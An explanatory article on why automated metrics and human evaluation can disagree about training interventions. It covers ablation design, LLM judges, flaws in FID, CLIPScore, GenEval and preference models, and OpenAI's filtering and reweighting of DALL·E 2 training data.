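# When automated metrics and human inspection disagree about training interventions

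## How a training change is tested, and what it means for two tests to disagree

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples to write text or produce images. A training intervention is a deliberate change to how the model learns, made to change how it behaves. Developers may remove documents from the training data, alter the training objective, or fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. To find out whether the intervention worked, they score the model's outputs with a program or another model (an automated metric), ask people to judge them, or do both. Sometimes the scores improve but people see no improvement, or people see an improvement that the scores don't show.

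### The ablation

Researchers usually test an intervention with an ablation, which compares two models that differ only in whether one component or intervention is present. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and found that 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. Reviewers often ask for ablations, and nearly half of the papers submitted from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned them.

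In an invented example, a developer trains the same language model twice, with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens (the word fragments that such models read). The first run uses the whole body of text. For the second, the developer filters out documents full of insults and threats. Each model then continues the same 1,000 prompts. A toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be abusive, flags 160 continuations from the unfiltered model and 95 from the filtered one. Three people also read every continuation and, by majority vote, judge 100 from the unfiltered model and 50 from the filtered one to be toxic. Because nothing else differs between the two runs, the developer can attribute the drop to the filter.

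Keeping everything else equal takes care. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so a filtered model might differ because it was trained on less text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the filtered models on part of the smaller dataset a second time, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Training runs with different random seeds can also produce different models. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) repeated each experiment with three seeds and averaged the results.

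### Fixed questions and open-ended reading

The three raters in the example perform a human evaluation, in which several people answer fixed questions about each output. An OpenAI paper on safety training, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), describes a typical design. Reviewers saw two replies to the same prompt side by side, in random order and without the models' names. They rated each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), then ranked the replies for helpfulness and balance. This yields an average with a margin of error, and another team can repeat the evaluation. But the reviewers report only on what the questions cover. If a model gives every user the same harmless answer, a rater who scores replies one at a time may mark each one safe and never learn of the repetition.

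In human inspection, someone reads a batch of outputs and looks for anything odd, without a set procedure. An inspector can notice a fault that nobody thought to ask about, but cannot estimate how common it is from a handful of samples. A second inspector may read different samples or see no problem in the same ones.

Many teams start with inspection. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), 12 of the 19 practitioners interviewed about products built on language models described beginning with informal "vibe checks". One used these first prompts to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch for users to rate. Most of the 13 researchers in *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) often started with automatic metrics instead. They still relied on reading outputs, typically five to ten at a time, to decide whether a prompt worked. One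 complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for reading the full record of a run, because a high task score can hide a dangerous action along the way.

The closest study of how developers combine metrics and inspection comes from image generation. In *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023) interviewed four people who trained or evaluated image models. All four glanced at a few samples early in training to check that nothing had broken, watched the metrics until these passed a threshold, and then inspected images again. One developer looked at about 64 images per step and never more than 100. Another inspected at least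 200 when working alone but about 50 with a team, because a group found it hard to agree on more. All four were dissatisfied with the field's main metric, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and had seen cases where it did not match human judgment. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones.

In a second stage, Assogba and colleagues watched five people, three of them from the first group, use a tool that sorts tens of thousands of images into clusters. Four of the five were surprised to find that a face generator produced face paint poorly. One participant, who had helped to train that model, had not known that it could not produce a style of fuzzy winter hat that was fairly common in its training data. No rating form would have covered that fault. Metrics did help the participants find the face paint problem, because they opened clusters with low "precision",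 a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Inspection was also uneven. In another model, one cluster held 100 practically identical images, but one participant looked at it without recognising the fault and another never opened it.

The tool's makers studied six people at one company in hour-long sessions. The study documents a way of working and some faults that people caught by looking. It cannot show how many developers work this way or how often they miss faults.

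### Right about models, wrong about outputs

A metric and a group of raters can agree in two senses. System-level agreement means that they rank whole models in the same order. Item-level agreement means that they give the same verdict on a single output. The table extends the invented example with a third model trained with a stricter filter. Each row covers 1,000 outputs.

| Model | Flagged by classifier | Toxic according to raters | Flagged and toxic | Flagged, not toxic | Toxic, not flagged |
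|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 160 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Filter | 95 | 50 | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Stricter filter | 60 | 20 | 12 | 48 | 8 |

The classifier and the raters put the three models in the same order, so system-level agreement is perfect. But the raters call only 127 of the 315 flagged outputs toxic. The other 188 are false positives, outputs that the metric flags for a property that people do not find in them. The classifier also misses 43 of the 170 outputs that the raters call toxic.

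The ranking survives because the classifier's mistakes happen to raise all three totals without changing their order. Suppose the stricter filter led its model to write more often about a subject that the classifier mislabels as abuse, and false positives among that model's outputs rose from 48 to 90. The classifier would flag 102 outputs and rank the stricter filter below the ordinary one, although the raters would still find the stricter filter's model the least toxic of the three.

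In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), two judges count the errors in each output. Item-level agreement is the correlation between their counts across individual outputs. System-level agreement is the correlation between their average counts for each model. Averaging lets overcounts and undercounts cancel out, so system-level agreement can be high when item-level agreement is low. The system-level correlation also uses far fewer data points, one per model.

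Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both single verdicts and model rankings, using the same 4,000 comparisons. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Five LLM judges (language models that grade other models' outputs) then decided each comparison again. For single verdicts, Han and Kim used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. For the ranking of the nine models, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

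Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only weakly with the voters on individual items, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. Yet both ranked the nine models almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89, meaning that 2 of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna did poorly on both individual items and the ranking, with a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. The median tau across the five judges was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold for a stable ranking that Han and Kim had set in advance. Nine models is a small sample, but it is enough to show that a judge with weak item-level agreement cannot be assumed to rank models correctly.

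Which level matters depends on the use. "The filter made the model less toxic" is a claim about whole models, but a filter that removes documents and a safeguard that blocks replies both work on one item at a time.

### Four explanations for a disagreement

The two tests in the example would disagree if, after filtering, the classifier flagged fewer outputs as toxic but the raters flagged more. There are four possible explanations for this, and several can be true at once.

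1. The metric is biased.
2. The human sample is too small or too noisy.
3. The two tests measure different properties.
4. The two tests ran on different prompts.

A biased metric errs consistently, and it distorts a comparison when it errs more for one model than for the other. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favoured models from their own provider more than the human voters did. Collecting more verdicts does not remove the bias. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, three judges failed to settle on the voters' preferred model in a quarter or more of the pairs tested, because they favoured the other model or were too evenly split.

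Noise shrinks with more data. If the raters read 100 outputs from each model and call 10 from one and 5 from the other toxic, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so the filter may have done nothing. With 1,000 outputs from each model and the same rates, the margin falls to about 2. Automated tests have the same problem on small samples. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own outputs, describes a 10-prompt test in which the refusal rate appeared to fall by 10 points. The effect did not replicate with 50 prompts, but the larger test could only rule out changes of about 11 points or more, so a real loss of safety was still possible.

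Bias and noise can be hard to tell apart when each output has a single human verdict. In comparisons where three judges from different providers each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an odd choice, and Han and Kim could not separate the two. But across 23 pairs of models, where individual voters' quirks average out, the judges shared only one wrong conclusion, which suggests that noisy votes explain much of the disagreement.

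In the third case, both tests may be accurate, but each defines "safety" in its own way. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which compares LLM judges with human annotators, acknowledges that its annotators received a detailed rubric, examples and training on what safety meant, while the judges had less explicit guidance. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the difference in instructions. Plaut found a similar problem in an existing test for AI agents, where the instructions for grading helpfulness were largely about whether the agent had completed its task safely. He removed the references to safety so that the helpfulness and safety scores would measure different things.

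Different prompts are the easiest explanation to overlook, because both reports can describe the same pair of models. A classifier may have scored replies to a public set of provocative prompts while the raters read ordinary conversations. Giving both tests the same outputs fixes this. If developers worry that test prompts do not resemble real use, they can take prompts from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes past conversations and has the new model write the next reply, then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common each will be after release.

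It makes sense to check the prompts and the wording of the questions first, since that only requires reading the two protocols. But calling the metric biased requires enough human verdicts, on the same outputs and the same question, to show that its errors favour one model.

### Why safety claims are harder

Claims about quality usually concern typical outputs, which a few hundred samples represent fairly well, but claims about safety often concern the worst outputs, which may be too rare to appear in a test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies. A test of 1,000 replies will contain no dangerous answers about 90% of the time, while a million replies to users will contain about 100. If an intervention halves the rate, the same test will most likely find no dangerous answers from either the original or the changed model, and neither raters nor a perfect classifier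 could then tell the two apart.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe this mismatch in scale in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They stress that the mismatch remains even when the test prompts are perfectly representative. As a partial solution, they estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample. When they forecast misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, the estimate fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful for planning, but much too coarse to show that an intervention halved a risk. Simulated deployment also loses resolution once events become rare enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. Automated metrics can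 cover far more outputs than people can read, but as toxic outputs become rarer, false positives tend to make up more of what a classifier flags, as in the last row of the table.

The other difficulty is that developers often build the intervention with the same kind of classifier that later grades it. For example, a toxicity classifier might detect swearing but miss polite contempt. If developers use it to filter the training data, it removes the swearing and leaves the contempt, so the model learns to swear less but can still be contemptuous. If they then use it to grade the model, it misses the contempt again, and its scores show a larger improvement than readers would find.

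One experiment in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) had this overlap. They used Perspective API, a common toxicity classifier, both to filter the training data and to score the resulting models. They chose it as the filter because it best matched the target of the automatic evaluation. For another intervention, which screened the model's replies as it produced them, they used a separate classifier to avoid the overlap, and they also had at least three people rate each sampled output.

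The link was looser in O'Brien and colleagues' work. They drew their filter's keywords from documents that accompany WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and then used WMDP-Bio to measure what the models knew. The filter and the test were therefore both based on one project's view of which knowledge is dangerous, although the test would not miss knowledge just because the keywords did. Plaut separated training from testing more fully by training models on one LLM judge's scores and grading them with another, so that a model could not earn a good grade merely by learning the first judge's quirks. Any blind spot the judges shared would still go unnoticed.

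## Image quality scores that missed or reversed what people saw

Assogba and colleagues interviewed four image developers, all of whom had seen FID disagree with human judgment. Researchers who build text-to-image models usually report FID as a measure of realism and CLIPScore as a measure of how well an image matches its prompt. In one published ablation, two models scored about the same on both metrics, but raters preferred one of them on a different set of prompts. In another published comparison, the model that people liked best had the worst FID.

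### What FID and CLIPScore calculate

FID compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, usually 50,000 of each. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe the standard calculation:

1. Run every image through Inception-V3, a network that learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Keep the 2,048 numbers, called features, that the network computes just before it picks a category.
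2. For each set, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance, which records how much the features vary and which ones rise and fall together. This treats each set as a Gaussian, a bell curve extended to 2,048 dimensions.
3. Calculate the distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the features for the real images, m′ and C′ are those for the generated images, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term grows when the average features differ, and the second grows when the features vary in different ways. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the two sets have the same feature mean and covariance.

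With one feature, the formula reduces to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where s and s′ are the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in generated images, the score is (3 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

FID does not use the prompts, so swapping a model's images for any two prompts would not change its score. It also cannot score a single image, so researchers cannot check whether it agrees with people about individual images. Because it combines realism and variety in one number, a model with realistic but repetitive images can score the same as one with varied but flawed images. The score also depends on the number of images and the method used to resize them.

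CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores one image at a time. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the caption belongs to the image and further apart when it does not. CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is higher when they point in similar directions.

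CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt but not with real images, so an image can score well and still look fake. It also gives a single number for the whole prompt, which doesn't show which part the image failed to match. CLIP is poor at counting, as Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) note in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, so if the prompt specifies three cats, an image with four may score about as well as one with three.

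### Imagen's text encoders

Saharia and colleagues at Google built Imagen, a text-to-image system. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A diffusion model then uses the vectors to turn random noise into a small image, step by step, and two more models enlarge it. The researchers compared several ready-made encoders, including CLIP's text network and T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a 300-million-parameter diffusion model on the output of each.

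"Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding" compared image generators that used either T5-XXL or CLIP as the text encoder. On captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the two scored about equally on both FID and CLIPScore. On these scores alone, a developer would have had no reason to choose one encoder over the other.

The researchers wrote DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, for the human evaluation. Some prompts test counting, colours or positions, and others contain rare words, misspellings or unlikely scenes such as "A horse riding an astronaut." For each prompt, a rater saw eight images from each model. The rater chose which set had higher quality and which better represented the text, or said they were indifferent. Each category had 25 raters, or 275 in all, and the researchers did not screen out unreliable raters.

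Raters preferred the images from the T5-XXL model, especially for how well they matched the text. In their summary, Saharia and colleagues mention a preference in all 11 categories, but in their detailed account in the appendix they claim this only for the match with the text, not for image quality.

The human and automated evaluations used different prompts and different models, so the results don't establish that the automated metrics missed an improvement people could see. The 300-million-parameter models did poorly on DrawBench in early tests, so the researchers trained new ones with 1 billion parameters for the human raters. The appendix gives no human comparison of the two encoders on COCO and no CLIPScore results on DrawBench, so half of the table below is empty.

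| Prompts | FID and CLIPScore | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | About equal (300 million parameters) | Not reported |
| DrawBench | Not reported | T5-XXL preferred (1 billion parameters) |

Raters might also have found the encoders equal on COCO. They scored the finished Imagen system's COCO images 91.4 out of 100 for matching the caption, compared with 91.9 for the real photographs, which leaves little room for a better encoder to score higher. Saharia and colleagues say that COCO's limited range of prompts makes it hard to tell models apart. CLIPScore might also have favoured T5-XXL if they had run it on DrawBench.

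The metric could still be partly at fault. CLIPScore uses CLIP to score images from a model that also uses CLIP to encode the prompt. If CLIP encodes part of a prompt incorrectly, the model may draw the wrong thing and the score may not reflect the error. A similar problem arises when the same toxicity classifier is used to filter the training data and grade the result. Testing this would require comparing human ratings with CLIPScore on the same images. The ablation does show that equal scores on easy prompts are weak evidence that two models will be equal on hard ones.

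### SDXL and the worst FID of three

The disagreement was sharper for SDXL, a version of the Stable Diffusion image generator. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) made the main network three times larger than in earlier versions, added a second text encoder and gave the model the original size and cropping of each training image as input. They also trained an optional refiner, a second model that improves fine detail.

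In a user study, people picked their favourite image from four options. SDXL with the refiner won 48.4% of the choices and SDXL alone won 36.9%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.9% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 won 6.7%. Yet on 10,000 captioned COCO images, SDXL had a worse FID than both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and its CLIPScore was only slightly better than theirs.

SDXL changed many things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change people liked. The company that built the model also ran the study, and Podell and colleagues don't say which prompts the users saw. But the preference was so large that noise is unlikely to explain it.

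A more plausible explanation is that the two tests measure different things. FID on COCO measures how closely a set of images resembles ordinary photographs, while users were choosing their favourite image. Podell and colleagues wanted SDXL to produce attractive images in many artistic styles, and they cite Kirstain and colleagues' earlier finding that models with better FID on COCO tended to produce less attractive images. A model can therefore become more popular by producing images that look less like COCO photographs.

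CLIPScore may have missed some of SDXL's faults as well as its strengths. Podell and colleagues show an image of a penguin with a red hat and blue gloves, generated from a prompt that asked for a blue hat and red gloves. They suspect that the error comes partly from the text encoders, because CLIP's training includes few examples that require distinguishing such swaps. CLIPScore is also based on CLIP, so it may have the same weakness.

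Podell and colleagues still used FID to test whether telling the model the original image size helped. They trained three smaller models on ImageNet. The model with this information had an FID of 36.5, compared with 39.8 for a model trained on the same images without it. They considered FID reasonable for this test because Inception-V3 was also trained on ImageNet.

### Testing FID against a thousand people

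Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, asked people whether images were real or fake, a question much closer to what FID is supposed to measure. They tested 41 models, each trained on one of four image collections: CIFAR10 (very small pictures of objects), ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and LSUN-Bedroom. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses, each to a single image that was either generated or a real one from the same collection. The researchers adapted this design from an earlier test called HYPE. They scored each model by the human error rate, the share of wrong answers, which is higher when the model's images are more convincing.

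Stein and colleagues used no prompts and didn't ask people which images they liked, but outside CIFAR10 they still found no strong correlation between the human error rate and any common metric based on Inception-V3. Diffusion models produced the most convincing images on every dataset except FFHQ, where they did about as well as GANs, an older type of image generator. But GANs often had the better FID. The mismatch also appeared on ImageNet, which weakens Podell and colleagues' reason for trusting FID there.

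Stein and colleagues found that differences in variety did not explain the mismatch between diffusion models' worse FIDs and people's judgments. Variety could have mattered because FID also depends on it, and a person who judges one image at a time cannot see that a model keeps producing similar images. But when they measured variety within each ImageNet category, one GAN, GigaGAN, was further from the variety of the real images than most diffusion models were and still had a better FID. Participants also did not mistake rare real photographs for fakes more often than common ones, so they were not simply rejecting unusual pictures.

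The main cause was the network that supplies the features. Stein and colleagues kept the same distance formula but replaced Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied set of images without category labels. The new score agreed much better with the participants' judgments. Since the images, human verdicts and formula stayed the same, this is good evidence that the metric was biased. Changing the network does not fix FID's other gaps. For example, the score still takes no account of the prompt.

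Human judgments of realism and FID also missed copying. A model that reproduces its training images can do well on both because its images match real ones. Stein and colleagues searched directly for near-identical pairs of generated and training images and found that most of the models trained on CIFAR10 had reproduced some training images exactly. Existing copy-detection metrics did not reliably identify this.

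### How FID can improve while the images stay the same

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already found what was wrong with Inception-V3's features by mapping which parts of an image affect FID most. For pictures of faces, these parts were usually outside the face. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, but it has categories such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard". A face generator can therefore improve its FID by producing seat belts and bow ties as often as they appear in the real photographs.

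To test this, they left StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, unchanged and selected which of its images to score. They sorted 50,000 real images by Inception-V3's top predicted category, then picked generated images until each category had as many generated images as real ones. Across five image collections, FID improved by 8% to 11%. The same distance calculated with CLIP features improved by at most about 2%.

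They then generated 250,000 images and used a program to find the selection with the lowest FID. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 for faces and from 12.96 to 3.59, a 72% drop, for pictures of places. The researchers saw no clear difference in the images, although an improvement of that size should be obvious to anyone looking at them. Images that the program tended to select had visible faults about as often as images it tended to leave out. This judgment rests on the researchers' own viewing and on the much smaller changes in the other scores, not on a panel of raters.

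The same thing can happen by accident during training. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Projected FastGAN uses a network already trained on ImageNet as part of its discriminator, which greatly improves FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared its faces with StyleGAN2's when the two models had similar FIDs. Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted, and an earlier human study by its developers had also found them worse and less varied. The discriminator probably trained the generator to reproduce the ImageNet features that FID measures. A developer who added an ImageNet network to the training and then checked only FID would overestimate the benefit.

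Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful for some purposes. A very high score is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and the score is dependable for tracking a single training run. When small adjustments to a model's settings improve FID, the images usually improve too. FID is most likely to mislead when the models being compared differ substantially in architecture or training, as the three Stable Diffusion versions did. In those cases, the researchers recommend at least recalculating FID with features from a network not trained on ImageNet.

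### A benchmark that became less accurate

FID was flawed from the start, but a metric can also agree with people at first and lose that agreement as models improve. This happened to GenEval, a popular test of whether images follow simple prompts. Its 553 prompts ask for particular objects, colours, counts or positions. An object detector finds the objects in each image, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program calculates their positions. When GenEval appeared in 2023, its results matched human judgment on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the human annotators all agreed.

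Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked it again with eight models released between 2022 and 2025. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt. They judged separately whether the objects were well formed, so that they would not mark an image as failing to match the prompt just because it was ugly. The majority verdict counted, and all three annotators agreed on 85% of images. Six of the models produced a second set of images from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. The study collected 23,226 annotations in total. The table shows the results for the original prompts.

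| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Human minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

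(Because of rounding, two of the differences are 0.1 away from what the scores in the table would give.)

GenEval was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. New models are often only 2 or 3 points ahead of earlier ones on GenEval, so errors of this size can easily hide or reverse an improvement. GenEval still puts 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people, but two of its three mistakes involve Gemini, which people ranked first and GenEval ranked third.

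The detector was trained on COCO photographs, and newer models produce images that look less like them. Dining tables in COCO are usually photographed from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector found a dining table in Stable Diffusion 2.1's image but none in Bagel's image for the same prompt. Any detector trained on older images may develop the same problem, including the nudity detectors that developers use to test safety measures.

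The errors also hid the fact that some models were close to the test's maximum score. With the longer prompts, annotators gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image between 94.8 and 96.7, while their GenEval scores were between 79.6 and 87.2. A developer relying only on GenEval could waste time trying to fix mistakes that the models no longer made.

Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts that combine up to ten requirements. Annotators judged that the best of the eight models met every requirement in only 35.8% of cases. The test's automated score, Soft-TIFA, checks each requirement separately with a model that answers questions about images, then combines the answers. If one image meets its prompt and another does not, Soft-TIFA gives the correct image the higher score 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which is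 based on one question about the whole prompt. Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to stay accurate for longer but recommend regularly checking it against human judgments.

Scores on the new test can also rise without any training. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) left the image generator unchanged and added a program that checked each image against the prompt, then edited it or generated a new one. The automated score rose from 34.2% to 71.5%, with an average of 13.6 calls to the generator or editor per prompt. Comparing two trained models therefore requires using the same procedure to produce images from both.

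### Preference models and guidance

FID and CLIPScore don't measure what people like, so researchers trained reward models, including HPS v2, ImageReward and PickScore, on human choices between images. These models score a new image by predicting how much people will like it. Their scores should suit a case like SDXL better than FID does, but some can rise even when the images get worse.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) traces the problem to guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates:

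final estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The number w is the guidance scale. At 1, the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. Higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, so images follow the prompt more closely, but very high values produce garish colours and visible faults. Saharia and colleagues traced these problems in Imagen to pixel values outside the range of the training data.

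Guidance is a sampling setting, which means that anyone can change it when generating an image, without retraining the model. For SDXL and the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", HPS v2 gave these scores:

| Guidance scale | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| 5.5 | 31.45 |
| 10 | 32.23 |
| 15 | 32.57 |
| 20 | 32.60 |

The score kept rising although the images at the highest settings were visibly damaged. This result covers only one prompt, and the description of the damage is based on the paper's own examples rather than a panel of raters. Over 100 prompts, the average HPS v2 score was 28.51 at a guidance scale of 5.5 and higher at all eight larger settings (28.68 to 29.30), but it did not rise steadily from one setting to the next.

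In a simpler test, the researchers changed only the colour saturation of 20 real photographs. HPS v2 and ImageReward each gave significantly higher scores to the more saturated versions for 14 of the 20. People often like vivid colours, so the models may have learned this preference and then applied it to images far more saturated than people would choose.

Not every metric was wrong in this way. In the test with 100 prompts, an aesthetics score that ignores the prompt fell from 6.11 to about 6.0 at the two highest settings. On COCO captions, FID worsened from 13.6 to 14.2 when the guidance scale rose from 5.5 to 10.8. FID was badly wrong about SDXL, but here it moved in the right direction, while the scores from models trained on human choices did not.

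The bias matters because researchers use these scores to decide whether a new method works. *Guidance Matters* tested eight methods for improving how a diffusion model uses its prompt. Many of them raised the guidance indirectly, so part of their apparent benefit could have been achieved by turning up the ordinary guidance setting. To remove this advantage, the researchers calculated how far each method moved the image in the direction of ordinary guidance, then compared the method with ordinary guidance of the same strength. They still scored the images with HPS v2, but its bias now affected both sides about equally.

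They also built a method to show how easily the usual test could mislead. It blanks out random parts of the prompt and uses the result as an extra source of guidance. It scored higher than ordinary guidance on HPS v2 for 62% of prompts in the usual comparison, but for only 48% when the guidance strengths matched. A method called Z-Sampling still scored higher on 74% of prompts, down from 90%, so it probably did more than strengthen the guidance.

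An ablation of a training change also needs to control for guidance scale. If one model responds more strongly to guidance, comparing models at a single scale can make that response look like an improvement in what the model learned. In their COCO ablation, Saharia and colleagues dealt with this by testing each text encoder at 13 guidance scales, from 1 to 10, and comparing the resulting curves.

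## Keeping sexual and violent content out of image generators

Developers can try to stop an image generator from producing sexual or violent pictures by removing such pictures from the training data or by altering the model after training. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had filtered the data for DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The filter reduced explicit content, but it also changed how the model depicted people. The researchers noticed the change by looking at images, then used measurements to find the cause.

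### The DALL·E 2 filter

The researchers trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content, starting with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. People then labelled more images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. Some were images that the current version had flagged, many of them harmless, and others resembled violations that the classifiers tended to miss. The researchers set the final thresholds to catch as much violent and sexual material as possible, even if that meant removing many harmless images, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's content policy.

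To test the filters, the researchers trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic images when asked for them. But it also responded differently to some harmless prompts. For "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men.

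OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased. Either would cause the filters to remove more images of women.

A handful of samples could not show the extent of the problem, so the researchers counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%. Because the filters looked only at images, the captions were a partly independent check.

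The counts support the explanation but don't account for the size of the change. If the captions had mentioned men and women equally often before filtering, "woman" would still make up about 48% of the mentions afterwards, a much smaller shift than the one in the CEO images. The counts also cover only the training data, and the researchers published no count of men and women in the generated images.

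### Correcting the imbalance

The researchers made some of the remaining images count for more during training to undo the side effect of filtering. They explain the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If the filters remove 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and a model trained on them would probably draw too many cats. Doubling the training loss (the error that training reduces) for every dog has the same effect as including each dog twice, which restores the balance.

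In a real dataset, nobody can list every category that a filter has distorted. The researchers therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had it estimate which dataset each image came from. They calculated the weight as follows:

weight = probability of unfiltered ÷ probability of filtered

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. In the example with cats and dogs, a classifier that could only tell the two animals apart would give each dog a 60% chance and each cat about 43%. The weights would be 1.5 and 0.75, so a dog would again count twice as much as a cat.

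The researchers kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rule. It would then have given every remaining image the same weight, since all of them had passed the filters, and the imbalance would have stayed.

After fine-tuning with the new weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where the researchers had noticed bias. The weighted keyword counts improved too, with reductions of 1% for "man" and −1% (a slight increase) for "woman". In this comparison, OpenAI lists the original reductions as 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman", the opposite of what it reported earlier. The earlier order fits the rest of the account, since a filter that removed more men would not explain the CEO images. With either order, the gap between the two words shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

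The correction had a limited aim. It brought the model closer to its unfiltered counterpart, which already drew more male CEOs than female ones.

For its next model, OpenAI also loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more data for training and reduced the bias against generating women.

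### Removing duplicates

Early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced their training images. To measure how often, the researchers generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data. A program ranked the results by how closely each resembled the training image paired with its prompt, and the researchers checked the closest matches by hand. They found only a few hundred real copies, less than 1% of the total.

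Looking at the copies also revealed the cause. Almost all were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the dataset might contain the same drawing of a clock set to one o'clock, two o'clock, and so on. An automated search confirmed that every copied image had near-duplicates.

The researchers then used a program to find groups of similar images and keep one from each. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Many of the removed images differed in meaningful ways, like the clocks, so the researchers worried that removing them would make the model worse. They used the same settings to train one model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, and asked people to compare the results. The evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on less data.

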